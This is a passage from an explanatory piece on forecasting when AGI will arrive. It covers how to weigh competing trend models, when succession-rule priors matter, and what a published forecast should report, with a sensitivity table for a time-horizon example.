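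Averaging does make sense for models that interpret the same evidence differently. In the time-horizon example, the forecaster gives equal weight to doubling times of 3.6 months and about 6.4 months (196 days). If the horizon then follows the faster trend for a year, the weight on that trend rises to about 75%, given the assumed random variation. The forecaster should keep both growth rates as possibilities instead of predicting one halfway between them. Todd often predicted a point halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and he gives this as a main reason his forecasts were too slow. He had forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September.

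The same reweighting applies when a trend model makes a bad forecast. Lifland and colleagues' model gave the recent acceleration less than a 4% chance, so its weight relative to a model that gave 40% should fall by at least nine tenths.

### When the prior still matters

A succession rule adds little when forecasters can measure what fraction of the progress toward a goal has been made and how fast the rest is being made. Davidson gives the number of transistors on a chip as an example. For AGI, the measurement may leave out something essential, in which case forecasters can fall back on the prior.

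In the time-horizon example, the forecaster gives a 30% chance that no horizon would be enough for AGI, and the hazard in that case is zero. A succession rule would be more reasonable there, since AGI could still arrive by another route. The change hardly affects the forecast for the next few years. But if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, that 30% will have grown to more than 95%, and the forecast for the following decade will come almost entirely from the prior. A trend that stalls has a similar effect, because the measurements no longer give any reason to expect AI to cross the threshold.

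An unknown threshold also needs a prior, but a succession rule can be the wrong choice. Davidson supposes that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP of computation and that the forecaster is 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ would be enough. If each tenfold increase in computation counts as a trial, the rule gives a more than 50% chance of AGI by 10²³ FLOP, because its long tail leaves most of the remaining probability near 10²⁰. He recommends giving each tenfold increase the same probability instead, which lowers the chance by 10²³ to about 14%.

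### Reporting the forecast

Two forecasters can agree about the evidence and still publish very different dates because they made different choices along the way. Readers can compare their forecasts if each one states:

1. The definition of AGI, the test for it, and whether any system might already have passed.
2. The clock, with the growth assumed for it if it counts research effort or computing power.
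3. The start time, and the initial weights if there are several models.
4. What stays fixed when the hazard curve changes, such as the median wait or the chance of success in the first century.
5. The hazard for each year, as well as the halfway date.
6. A sensitivity table that shows how the answer changes with each important input.

For the time-horizon example, the base case could use Davidson's definition, calendar time, equal weights on the two doubling times, and a 30% chance that no horizon is enough. If none is, the forecaster falls back on the 1/300 rule, counted from 1956. With these assumptions, AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2031. The yearly hazard rises to about 21% in 2030 and falls to about 3% by 2036, which the median date alone wouldn't show.

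| Change to the base case | AGI by the end of 2036 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2031 |
| Doubling every 196 days only | 70% | 2033 |
| Threshold ten times as high | 68% | 2033 |
| 50% chance that no horizon is enough | 51% | 2035 |
| Laplace's rule as the fallback | 73% | 2031 |
| Growth stops at the end of 2028 | 14% | 2311 |
| Growth stops at the end of 2028, with Laplace's rule as the fallback | 21% | 2083 |

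In the last two rows, the forecaster relies on the fallback rule alone from 2029. Replacing the 1/300 rule with Laplace's rule barely changes the forecast while the trend continues, but it moves the halfway date by more than two centuries if the trend stalls.
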